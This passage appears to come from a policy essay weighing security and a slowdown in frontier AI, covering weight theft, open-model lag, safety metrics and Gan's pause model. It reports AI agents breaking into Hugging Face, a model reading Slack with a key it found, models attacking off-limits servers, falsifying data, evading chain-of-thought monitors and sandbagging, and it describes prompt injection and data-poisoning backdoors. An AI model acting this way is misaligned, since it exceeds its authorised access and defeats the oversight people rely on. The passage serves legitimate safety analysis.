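He points to two cases in which people have guarded something valuable while keeping it usable. Governments keep nuclear weapons ready for use, and nobody has stolen and detonated one. The companies that verify the identity of websites protect secret keys that would be worth billions to a thief, though people around the world rely on those keys every day. Neither case closely resembles AI. A secret key is tiny and can stay inside one sealed device, whereas a developer runs a frontier model on thousands of chips in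 several places and replaces it every few months.

Brundage wants theft to cost much more than training an equivalent model, though he doesn't ask for perfect security. That standard gets harder to meet as models become more expensive to train. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost about $1 billion, and he expected that training runs would soon cost more than that, if they didn't already. A theft on Stuxnet's budget would then cost less than training the model.

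The argument for waiting requires that strong security for model weights be achievable, and Brundage's essay makes that more plausible. It does not show that the security will arrive in time. He wrote that the companies' gradual improvements would not stop sophisticated states from stealing the extremely powerful systems he expected very soon, and that work on secure AI was not keeping pace with AI progress. He proposes more research and shared costs, but someone who accepts his account of the problem could still conclude that developers should wait for that research to finish before building more capable models.

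### What a thief could get without stealing the weights

Protecting a model's weights from theft achieves little if an equally good model will soon be free to download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far the best models with published weights trail the best closed ones. The average lag was around three months in October 2025. From January to May 2026 it was four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in hacking. Epoch's October 2026 analysis found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Public tests may also understate the gap, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong that compared public with private tests. If so, the four-month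 lag would be nearly eight months.

A thief who steals today's best released model gets capabilities that an open model will probably give everyone in four to eight months. This greatly weakens the misuse version of the argument for slowing down. If the stolen model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, the open model that matches it will be just as dangerous, and better security at OpenAI or Anthropic won't prevent its release.

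A delay of a few months still has some value. Lohn notes that software companies can write a fix quickly, but users often take a long time to install it, and attackers can meanwhile study the fix to find the flaw. Keeping a strong hacking model from attackers for half a year gives defenders time to catch up on repairs. The delay may also be longer for some models. Epoch can only compare open models with closed ones it can test, while The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* is about the models that companies keep for internal use. A thief who took one of those would have a larger lead over open models than Epoch has measured.

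The lag between closed and open models also depends partly on the closed models. If Chinese developers of open models rely on distilling American ones, an American pause would lengthen the lag, and measured lags would understate how long a pause could keep a new capability from becoming widely available.

The lead version of the argument concerns only those few months, so a short lag doesn't defeat it. However, the developer may keep part of its lead after a theft, because a stolen model goes out of date and needs many chips to run, and this reduces the benefit of a pause. An Anthropic essay on the United States and China in 2028 described democracies as having a substantial lead in computing power. Suppose that the thief in the earlier example would still be two months behind. The expected lead is then 3.6 months with the pause and 3.2 without it. Pausing is still better, but by 0.4 months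 instead of 1.4, and only if q is below 40%.

Aschenbrenner rejects this objection. He thinks China may be able to build data centres faster than the United States, which would erase the US advantage in chips. He also argues that a model that can do AI research by itself doesn't go out of date in the usual way, because the thief can use it to develop its successor.

Securing the weights does little good if rivals learn how to make their own, and research secrets are harder to guard than weights. Dean thought that around 1,000 employees at the leading company had broad access to such secrets and that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might buy some. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting secrets at the highest levels would hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, because it means restricting ordinary conversations, documents and travel.

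Brundage replies that a thief still needs the hardware, and that people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation. Even if DeepSeek distilled one of OpenAI's models to make R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, R1 scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests.

Leaks of this kind are a reason not to rely on weight security alone, but they don't weaken the case for slowing down. A pause limits leaks through every channel, because a developer that has stopped improving its models has fewer new methods for spies to steal and no stronger model for rivals to distil. The AI Futures Project gives this as a reason for the United States to slow down even if China doesn't. The benefit ends when research resumes.

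China may also want American models less than Americans assume. Lohn described its incentives as mixed. Chinese companies try to get cheap, adequate models to as many users as possible, while American companies try to build the most capable model at any cost. China blocks American AI services and, as of April 2026, had not bought the advanced chips Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Its government also worries that foreign models might contain hidden triggers, a concern that extends to stolen weights because a thief can't easily check what the developer put in them. But Lohn also said that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips and that China was actively trying to acquire American expertise and models. Mixed incentives might lower p somewhat, but they are a weak reason to leave the weights unguarded.

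### Side effects of strict security

Strict security can slow the safety research that a lead is supposed to make possible. Much of that research consists of experiments on the most capable model available. Researchers train it in different ways, look for situations in which it misbehaves, and test whether monitoring software catches it. Under SL5, fewer people could use the model, many experiments would need approval, and researchers might not be allowed to take large amounts of data out of the secure area. This last restriction would most affect researchers who study a model's internal workings, because their data can reveal a lot about the weights.

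In the earlier example, the pause raised the expected lead from 1.8 to 3.2 months. If the new security rules cut safety researchers' output by half, they would do only 1.6 months' worth of work at the old rate in that time, less than if the developer hadn't paused. The pause increases the total amount of safety research only if the rules cut output by less than about 44%. Nobody has published a good estimate of the actual loss. A developer can reduce it by building tools for secure experiments in advance, which is another reason to start early.

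Better security might also encourage countries to race, because it matters less who wins when the loser will probably steal the model. Suppose that sole possession of the most powerful AI is worth 100 units to a government. The winner keeps sole possession only if the theft fails. If it succeeds, both countries have the model, whoever built it. The difference in value between winning and losing is therefore 100 units times the chance that theft fails. Reducing the chance of theft from 70% to 20% would raise that difference from 30 units to 80.

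Better security can make a rival race harder, because sole possession of a model becomes a larger prize. It also prevents the situation in which Aschenbrenner expects the most dangerous race to begin, when a theft has left two countries with the same model and neither dares to stop. Nobody has measured either effect, and the first depends on the rival government caring about sole possession. If Lohn is right that China is mainly competing to spread its models widely, better American security would probably not make it race much harder at present. That could change if Chinese leaders came to see AI as decisive in war.

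A rival that can't copy a model can still damage it. Lohn mentioned American studies in which researchers used only 250 documents to plant a hidden trigger in a model. An attacker could similarly tamper with a developer's training data, or with the software that monitors the model for bad behaviour. Limits on outgoing data would not stop this, and limits on incoming data are harder to impose because training needs so much of it. Attackers probably want to steal models more than sabotage them, but sabotage may become the easier option as theft gets harder. A developer that pauses to improve security therefore has to protect the model from tampering as well as copying, which takes more work and makes the pause longer.

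### When a developer can buy security without slowing down

A developer doesn't need to slow down if its defences will be ready before the model that needs them. Suppose it needs 24 months to finish SL5 but will train the first model that requires SL5 in 18 months. It can pause model development for six months, develop models at 75% of its present speed throughout, or finish the defences six months sooner. Money and government help can make the last option possible if the project is short of staff or equipment, but engineers will still need time to test a new design, find its weaknesses and rebuild it.

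Those who favour a light touch think companies will pay for security anyway. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2025) describes their reasoning, though it argues for serious security measures without delay. In their view, companies already want to prevent Chinese domination and technical catastrophes, so the government need only add export controls and let them innovate. Brundage identified a weakness in this reasoning. If hackers break into a company and the public never finds out, customers and the country suffer the damage while the company loses neither money nor reputation.

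Competition is another reason to doubt that companies will do enough to prevent theft. Aschenbrenner considered security measures that slow research by 10%. A company that adopted them alone would fall behind its competitors, but if every American company adopted them, the country would keep 90% of its speed and avoid losing its whole advantage to theft. A 10% slowdown loses 1.2 months of progress a year, so a six-month lead would last five years even against a rival that kept up the old American pace. If the measures slowed research by 50%, the lead would last one year. If the slowdown is only 10% and the rules bind every company, there is little reason for a separate pause.

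Governments can push AI companies to improve security in several ways. Brundage wants them to fund research on confidential computing and support free software that lets a company's employees use a model without being able to copy it. Lohn proposes mandatory security standards for developers with large computing budgets or at least $500 million in revenue, which could afford to meet them. He also thinks Congress should require assurances that AI companies can protect their technology before it gives them energy, financing or relief from regulation. This would press companies to improve security without requiring them to slow down, though a company that couldn't give the assurances might have to slow down for lack of support.

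AI Lab Watch suggests that companies start with the security tasks that AI won't speed up much, because AI will probably speed up some kinds of security engineering a great deal before SL5 becomes necessary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks take a long time and need planning now. An early pause in capability development would delay AI's help with security engineering, so it could slow the rest of the work.

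Whether all this is enough depends on when SL5 is ready and when the AI that needs it arrives, and nobody knows either date. Researchers at the AI Futures Project give median estimates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates coding. Suppose such a system needs SL5, and SL5 is ready in 2028 or 2029, as the task force's target and RAND's estimate imply. If the system arrives in 2030, developers can have the security in place without slowing down. If it could arrive in 2027, they would have to wait one or two years. The United States could wait alone for about one year at most, so a longer wait would require China to slow down too.

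## Is safety falling behind capability?

Developers can roughly measure how capable their models are, but they have no common unit for safety, so nobody can chart the two together to see whether the gap is growing. The evidence on safety is mixed. The newest models misbehave less than their predecessors in most tests, but it has become harder to tell whether the tests are right.

Both findings matter to the safety argument. A developer could get better at making models safe while getting worse at telling whether they are.

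### How fast capability is growing

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, in September 2026. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Sources disagree about whether growth is speeding up. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's benchmarking shows a steeper trend beginning with its Mythos models, while Epoch's independent testing showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

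METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview soon after that. METR's figures from January 2026 imply that it had doubled about every three months since 2024, and the British AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months. The often-quoted figure of seven months is an older METR estimate. In May METR warned that its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a limit Mythos Preview has already reached.

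### Why safety has no such index

Counting how often a model misbehaves is not enough to measure safety, because the harm also depends on how much people use the model and how much damage it can do. As a rough formula,

expected harm = N × m × h

where N is the number of tasks people give the model, m is the share of tasks on which it seriously misbehaves, and h is the average harm when it does. Rising capability tends to increase N and h, because people hand more work, and more important work, to a better model. If a new model misbehaves half as often but people use it for three times as many tasks, expected harm goes up by 50%. Developers publish test results that bear on m. Nobody has a good estimate of h, least of all for a catastrophe that has never happened.

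Some people look instead at the share of staff, research or computing power that a company devotes to safety. No leading developer regularly publishes such a figure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, notes that commercial considerations make it hard for developers to share information about their development processes and risk assessments.

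The share of computing power spent on safety would be hard to interpret anyway. If a company keeps safety at 5% of its computing power while the total triples, safety gets three times as much. It is also unclear what to count. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model's release, that it now monitors all of Astra's work with software tools for misbehaviour, at "significant compute cost". That could count as safety spending or as part of the cost of selling the product.

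### What outside assessors found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known outside attempt to grade AI companies on safety. In July, a panel of seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, including their risk assessments, governance and published safety policies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The institute had also graded eight of the nine in December 2025. Between the two editions, Meta's grade rose, four companies' grades fell and three stayed the same.

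Companies scored worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for preventing a catastrophe from much more powerful systems. In the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, the highest grade in this category is a D+ and six of the nine companies fail, but the institute's web page lists the highest grade as a C-.

These grades are some evidence that company practices are not improving as models become more powerful, but they do not measure how the models behave. Part of the criticism is that four of the leading companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute also advocates restraint and organised the 2023 open letter. The grades average seven people's opinions, so small changes may mean little.

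Bengio and colleagues found that models were becoming more reliable and secure on the whole and that safeguards were improving, but that reliable testing before release had become harder. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The International AI Safety Report's second interim update noted that the number of companies with such frameworks had more than doubled, but that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain. Unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically don't set numerical limits on risk.

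Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the review, drew a stronger conclusion in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from his office. He called the gap between the pace of the technology and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" a critical challenge. This is his informed judgement, and the review does not measure such a gap.

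Outside assessments also go out of date quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they publish updates between editions of their annual report because the field moves so fast. The evidence in the 2026 edition ends in December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting its evidence on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

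### Less misbehaviour in newer models

The best evidence that safety is keeping up comes from comparing successive models. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran the same tests on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How often the model did this in tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked its action | 5% | 0% |
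| Worked around a barrier such as an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits server during very hard hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in a research task (Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Received a serious flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the tests with the automatic reviewer and the barriers after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model to pass them. It designed the server test after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave the models nearly impossible hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the assignment. Sol attacked that target in more than half of its attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it created no training tasks to imitate this test, though it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training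 generally.

The replayed tasks come closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn of the unchanged conversation. Software simulated the results of their actions. A serious flag means the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

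In the formula, m has fallen by 53%, so expected harm has fallen too unless N × h has more than doubled. It may have, since Astra is the first model OpenAI rates "Critical" for hacking. This rating means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such ratings track how danger grows, so they are of little use for judging whether safeguards have kept up.

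Some of the apparent improvement from Sol to Astra could also come from misbehaviour that OpenAI can no longer detect. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the replayed tasks by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, and Astra's chain of thought is less revealing than Sol's. If the judge caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, which is hardly an improvement. A drop in detection that large seems unlikely, because a judge can often recognise a deleted file or a stolen key without reading the reasoning.

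The British AI Security Institute's test gave a worse result. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects unrelated to the assignment. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The Next Web reported later figures from the institute in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's hacking filters completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of the difference may reflect Astra's greater ability. The attack is harmful either way, so a fall in m on one set of tests is not enough to show that safety is keeping up with capability.

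### Stronger safeguards against misuse

Developers have also made it harder for outsiders to misuse or hijack their models. Bengio and colleagues found that attacks on safeguards succeeded less often than a year earlier, though still at a relatively high rate. Some successful attacks were simple, such as splitting a harmful request into small steps.

OpenAI's figures for 2026 are much better. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for the model in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of these attacks fell from 3.77% against Sol to 0.21% against Astra. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of success against Sol and about 330 against Astra.

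Gray Swan, an outside testing company, found a smaller improvement on its own set of 1,810 attacks. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, its attackers succeeded 27% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra, which is still a large gain for one generation. Whether safety keeps pace with capability depends partly on attackers, who can use better models to make many more attempts.

Most of these safeguards do nothing once a thief has the weights. Filtering the training data is more durable. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which developers kept a model from learning dangerous biology by leaving that material out of its training data. This also made the model harder to retrain for harm. But filtering is difficult because the datasets are enormous, filters make mistakes, and the same text may be useful to both a doctor and a terrorist.

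Tests also become less informative as models approach perfect scores. Astra scored 99.99% on one test of whether users can override a developer's instructions, so the next model can't do measurably better. OpenAI has dropped two older tests because recent models pass them almost every time, and it warns against comparing most scores with those in earlier system cards. Developers keep replacing the tests, so most comparisons cover only two or three models, which is another reason safety has no equivalent of Epoch's index.

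### Models that notice tests

A good test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

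That may be slightly too pessimistic. If Astra recognised a test in half of Apollo's runs and behaved perfectly in all of those, its rate of falsifying data in the other half would be 0.34% instead of the overall 0.17%. That is still far below Sol's 36%. When OpenAI counted only the replayed coding tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

However, both calculations assume that a model which suspects it is being tested will say so in its written reasoning. If Astra often suspects a test without mentioning it, nobody can tell how much of its good behaviour depends on that suspicion. OpenAI's other findings suggest that Astra leaves more out of its written reasoning than earlier models did.

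Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the British tests, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside projects only when it had correctly concluded they weren't real, the results exaggerate the danger. The institute is running further experiments on this, but it isn't much reassured by the possibility, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated and then attacked them.

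Tests can be misleading even when a model does not detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores barely changed.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

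If behaviour in tests is an unreliable guide, a developer can check the model's chain of thought for signs that it plans to cheat or deceive. Gizmodo noted that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper describing this method as valuable but "fragile". In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models.

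To measure this, OpenAI has one model perform a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first one did. A good monitor flags misbehaviour and does not flag harmless behaviour. The score, g-mean², is the product of its success rates on these two kinds of cases. A monitor that flags 80% of the misbehaviour and correctly leaves 90% of the harmless cases unflagged scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

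When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the decline has an apparently innocent cause: Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing, so the monitor has less to read. The difference mostly disappeared when both models reasoned at length, but it remained in a few tests because Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that something else had influenced.

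OpenAI also tested whether models can control what they write in their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words while still solving the problem. When the reasoning was roughly a thousand tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model with this ability could in principle leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. When OpenAI asked Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitor detecting it.

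Astra was following instructions in most of these experiments, so they show what it can do but are weak evidence of what it would choose to do. In one set of tests, a monitor caught nearly all of the sabotage when it could see everything and OpenAI had set it to flag anything doubtful. Monitors that saw only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need no written reasoning.

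But that category is growing. The British AI Security Institute's evaluations suggest that the length of the tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning may have increased about tenfold. A model's actions alone are also a poor guide to some kinds of misbehaviour. If a model does mediocre work on a safety experiment, its actions look much the same whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

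It is unclear whether the decline will continue. OpenAI does not know why Astra has so much more control over its reasoning, though it has some confidence that the model's new architecture is not a particular cause. That architecture, the looped transformer, passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before writing anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond a certain limit, which it has not disclosed, without new ways to show that its models are aligned. If the next few models decline as much as Astra did, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

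Researchers hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can replace some of what they are losing. Bengio and colleagues found that monitoring a model's internal computations can detect deception efficiently but not yet reliably, and that current methods depend on large simplifying assumptions. OpenAI says it is investigating this kind of monitoring as one alternative. So far, interpretability is a weak basis for claiming that safety is keeping up with capability.

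### Are capable models easier to steer?

Safety may get easier as models become more capable. A weak model may delete the wrong folder because it misunderstood the request, while a stronger one can work out what the user meant. Developers can also describe the conduct they want in ordinary language, and more capable models are better at applying those descriptions to new situations. OpenAI trained Astra on many examples of how its written principles apply, and Astra is more capable than Sol and better behaved on most tests.

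This fits the optimistic view but doesn't establish it. OpenAI changed Astra's training data and how it graded the model's behaviour, and those changes may explain the result. A model can also break a rule it understands. In the British tests, Astra considered the limits of its assignment in every run the institute examined for this, but still often went beyond them.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they believe developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, though they acknowledge that they do not fully defend the claim. Part of their evidence was that companies had failed at easier problems, such as stopping users from talking models into forbidden behaviour. The improvements of 2026 weaken that evidence. Their other main reason is that the hardest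 problems may appear only in systems so powerful that humanity could not recover from a failure. Results from today's models can neither confirm this nor rule it out.

### Behind in level or behind in rate

Safety is behind capability today in a limited sense. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular kind of harm. The Hugging Face break-in also showed that OpenAI was running agents it could not contain. In Carlsmith's terms, OpenAI's frontier was outside its safety range, at least in that setting. Neither point shows that present models could permanently escape human control. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities for that, though the best models have improved a good deal since the period their evidence covers.

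The claim that safety falls further behind every month has less support. Most recent comparisons of misbehaviour show improvement, and the British hacking test is the main exception. But these comparisons come largely from one company and cover one change of model, so they don't show that safety is keeping pace either, especially if N and h are rising quickly.

The evidence of a growing gap is stronger for developers' ability to check whether models are safe. Models recognise tests more often, developers keep running out of informative tests, and models' control over their written reasoning rose sharply across three OpenAI models. Three models are too few to establish a lasting trend, and OpenAI may find a way to reverse the rise. But if it continues, developers could make each new model safer and still have less reason to be sure that it is. They would then have to use any delay to develop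 better tests and monitoring, since more training against misbehaviour would not by itself show that the training had worked.

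## When does slowing down let safety catch up?

Slowing down lets safety catch up only if researchers use the extra time to learn how to make later models safer. They also have to learn fast enough to outweigh the danger of running the present models for longer.

A pause lets safety catch up if safety knowledge grows with time, as researchers experiment on the models they already have. But if the important problems appear only in stronger models, or researchers need stronger models to help them, then safety knowledge grows mainly with capability and a pause holds it back too. Nobody knows how much comes from each source. A developer could pause and then resume slowly if its safety research stopped making progress, but the months it spent finding out would carry some risk.

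### State hazard and step hazard

In a 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from running the models that people already have, so the total grows with every month they stay in use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability rises, however long the rise takes. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard, and it reduces step hazard only if safety research makes the step less dangerous in the meantime.

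In this invented example, moving to the next model carries a 6% chance of catastrophe, and the developer can move in six months or twelve. The table shows the risk of the move plus the risk of running the current model until then.

| Danger of the current model | Step after 6 months | Step after 12 months, no safety progress | Step after 12 months, research halves its danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
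| 0.2% a month | 7.2% | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| 1% a month | 12% | 18% | 15% |

If the research works, the delay is worthwhile with the safer current model but makes things worse with the more dangerous one, even though the research halves the danger of the step.

Carlsmith adds that dangers unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war, also build up while people wait. On this view, delay is worth it only while the danger from AI falls faster than the other dangers build up. He expects the first few years of a delay to meet that condition, because researchers would make the easiest safety gains first.

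### How productive does safety research have to be?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, builds an economic model to work out how productive safety research must be for a slowdown to succeed. The model's central unknown is safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. The model has four parts.

1. **Computing power.** A developer's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, 50% of it goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research.
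2. **Capability.** The period runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. Progress is slow at first and then accelerates, because stronger models speed up the research, and the second half of the climb takes only the last three months.
3. **Safety knowledge.** Research builds up a stock of knowledge that protects every later model. In the main scenario, a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Returns diminish, so putting all computing power into safety gives it 20 times the share but makes it only 2.74 times as fast.
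4. **Hazard.** The danger of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is

hazard per month = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, pace is how fast capability rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

The regulator must then make two promises before anyone knows how productive safety research is. The first is a risk ceiling, which limits the monthly hazard to about 4.9% across three companies, or 1.6% each. The second is a deadline, which limits how late any level of capability may arrive. Gan sets this limit at 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped.

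Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, catastrophe within a month is about 94% likely. Reducing the hazard to the ceiling requires halving it 5.8 times. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the developer needs at least 17.2 months.

The developer has 30 months, counting 18 months of full-speed development and 12 months of permitted delay. Safety research would take 17.2 months at Gan's fitted productivity, so it could still succeed with productivity as low as 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 0.57, of that value. At half the fitted productivity, the developer would need more than 34 months and would have to break one of the promises under any plan.

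Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it assumes the developer spends all 30 months and all its computing power on safety, which leaves nothing for building the next models.

### Learning first, then catching up

In Gan's solution, called learn-then-replay, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research for a year and doesn't advance capability. Then it follows its original development path, one year late.

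The plan works because the developer's computing power keeps growing during the pause. After a year it has quadrupled, so capability research that would have taken 50% of it a year earlier takes 12.5%. The other 87.5% can go to safety research for the remaining 18 months.

This version of the plan meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% for development at full speed with the fitted productivity. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months. Normal service then resumes with far more computing power, so they lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

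If the regulator can be more confident about safety research, the developer can give customers more.

| Plan | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Catastrophe risk at fitted productivity | Customer value lost over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
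| Learn for 12 months, then return to 5% for safety | 1.08 | 9%, and it breaks the ceiling | 4.7% |

Better evidence about safety productivity would therefore benefit customers substantially. If a regulator could rule out safety productivity below the fitted value, it could choose the second plan and cut the five-year loss by about two-thirds.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan's main inputs are judgements that the AI Futures Project offered as an example, and Gan says they are not estimates. They include the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the number of companies and the year of permitted delay.

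The productivity figure is based even less directly on evidence. The AI Futures Project guessed that good regulation could cut the risk from 75% to around 40%. Gan assumed that this reduction came from a 12-month pause at the start, and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. If the guess had been 60% instead of 40%, the same method would give a productivity figure less than half as high, and no plan could keep both promises at this ceiling.

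The 75% is also much higher than most estimates. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. If the chance at full speed were 25% and the ceiling stayed the same, the final model's hazard would be about 12 times the ceiling instead of 57 times, and the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 of the fitted value to about 0.35.

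Learn-then-replay also depends on early safety knowledge staying useful. If half of it stopped working as models grew stronger, the plan would work only if safety research were more productive than the fitted value implies. The question of time against capability matters most here, because a year spent studying today's models is worthwhile only if later models are similar enough.

The 8% is therefore not a forecast, but the structure of the calculation is useful. It shows that keeping a promise to limit both risk and delay requires a minimum level of safety productivity, and it shows which measurements would help establish that level.

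### Four ways to pace development

The AI Futures Project proposed four options for slowing American developers, which differ in what they do to safety research.

| Option | Rule | Effect on safety research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | It loses its computing power |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research | It gets five times the share that Gan assumes at full speed |
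| Older models for AI research | Developers may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | It gets no extra computing power and may have to use older models too |
| Risk ceiling | Each company must stay below a set risk, such as 1% existential risk a month | It grows if developers find it a good way to lower their assessed risk |

A full pause is the simplest option to enforce but the worst for safety research. The AI Futures Project treats it as a stopgap until something better is ready. In Gan's scenario, a developer that gives all its computing power to customers still learns something from watching its models in use, so safety knowledge grows at half the usual rate. If the developer instead moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, knowledge grows at 2.16 times the usual rate, more than four times as fast as in a pause without safety research.

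The compute floors leave a developer only 5% of its computing power for capability research. If returns diminish as Gan assumes, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% would make safety research about 60% faster.

The rule about older models slows progress most when models are improving fastest. It also delays when an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. The AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

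All of these restrictions can backfire if safety research achieves nothing. Gan found that compute floors would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer would spend longer at every dangerous level. A rule requiring much older models, with a 21-month lag, would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes near the end, when state hazard is highest.

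The AI Futures Project prefers the risk ceiling in principle. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would require the company to stay below the limit. This rewards anything that makes development safer. For example, a company might choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or withdraw a model it caught trying to influence its successor.

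The AI Futures Project acknowledges that such a ceiling depends on competent assessors who can withstand pressure from the companies. The ceiling might also encourage companies to reduce next month's danger while neglecting research that would reduce danger later.

A limit of 1% a month is also extremely permissive. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each ran at 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30. Gan's plan has a much lower total risk because its monthly risk stays well below the limit until the last models arrive.

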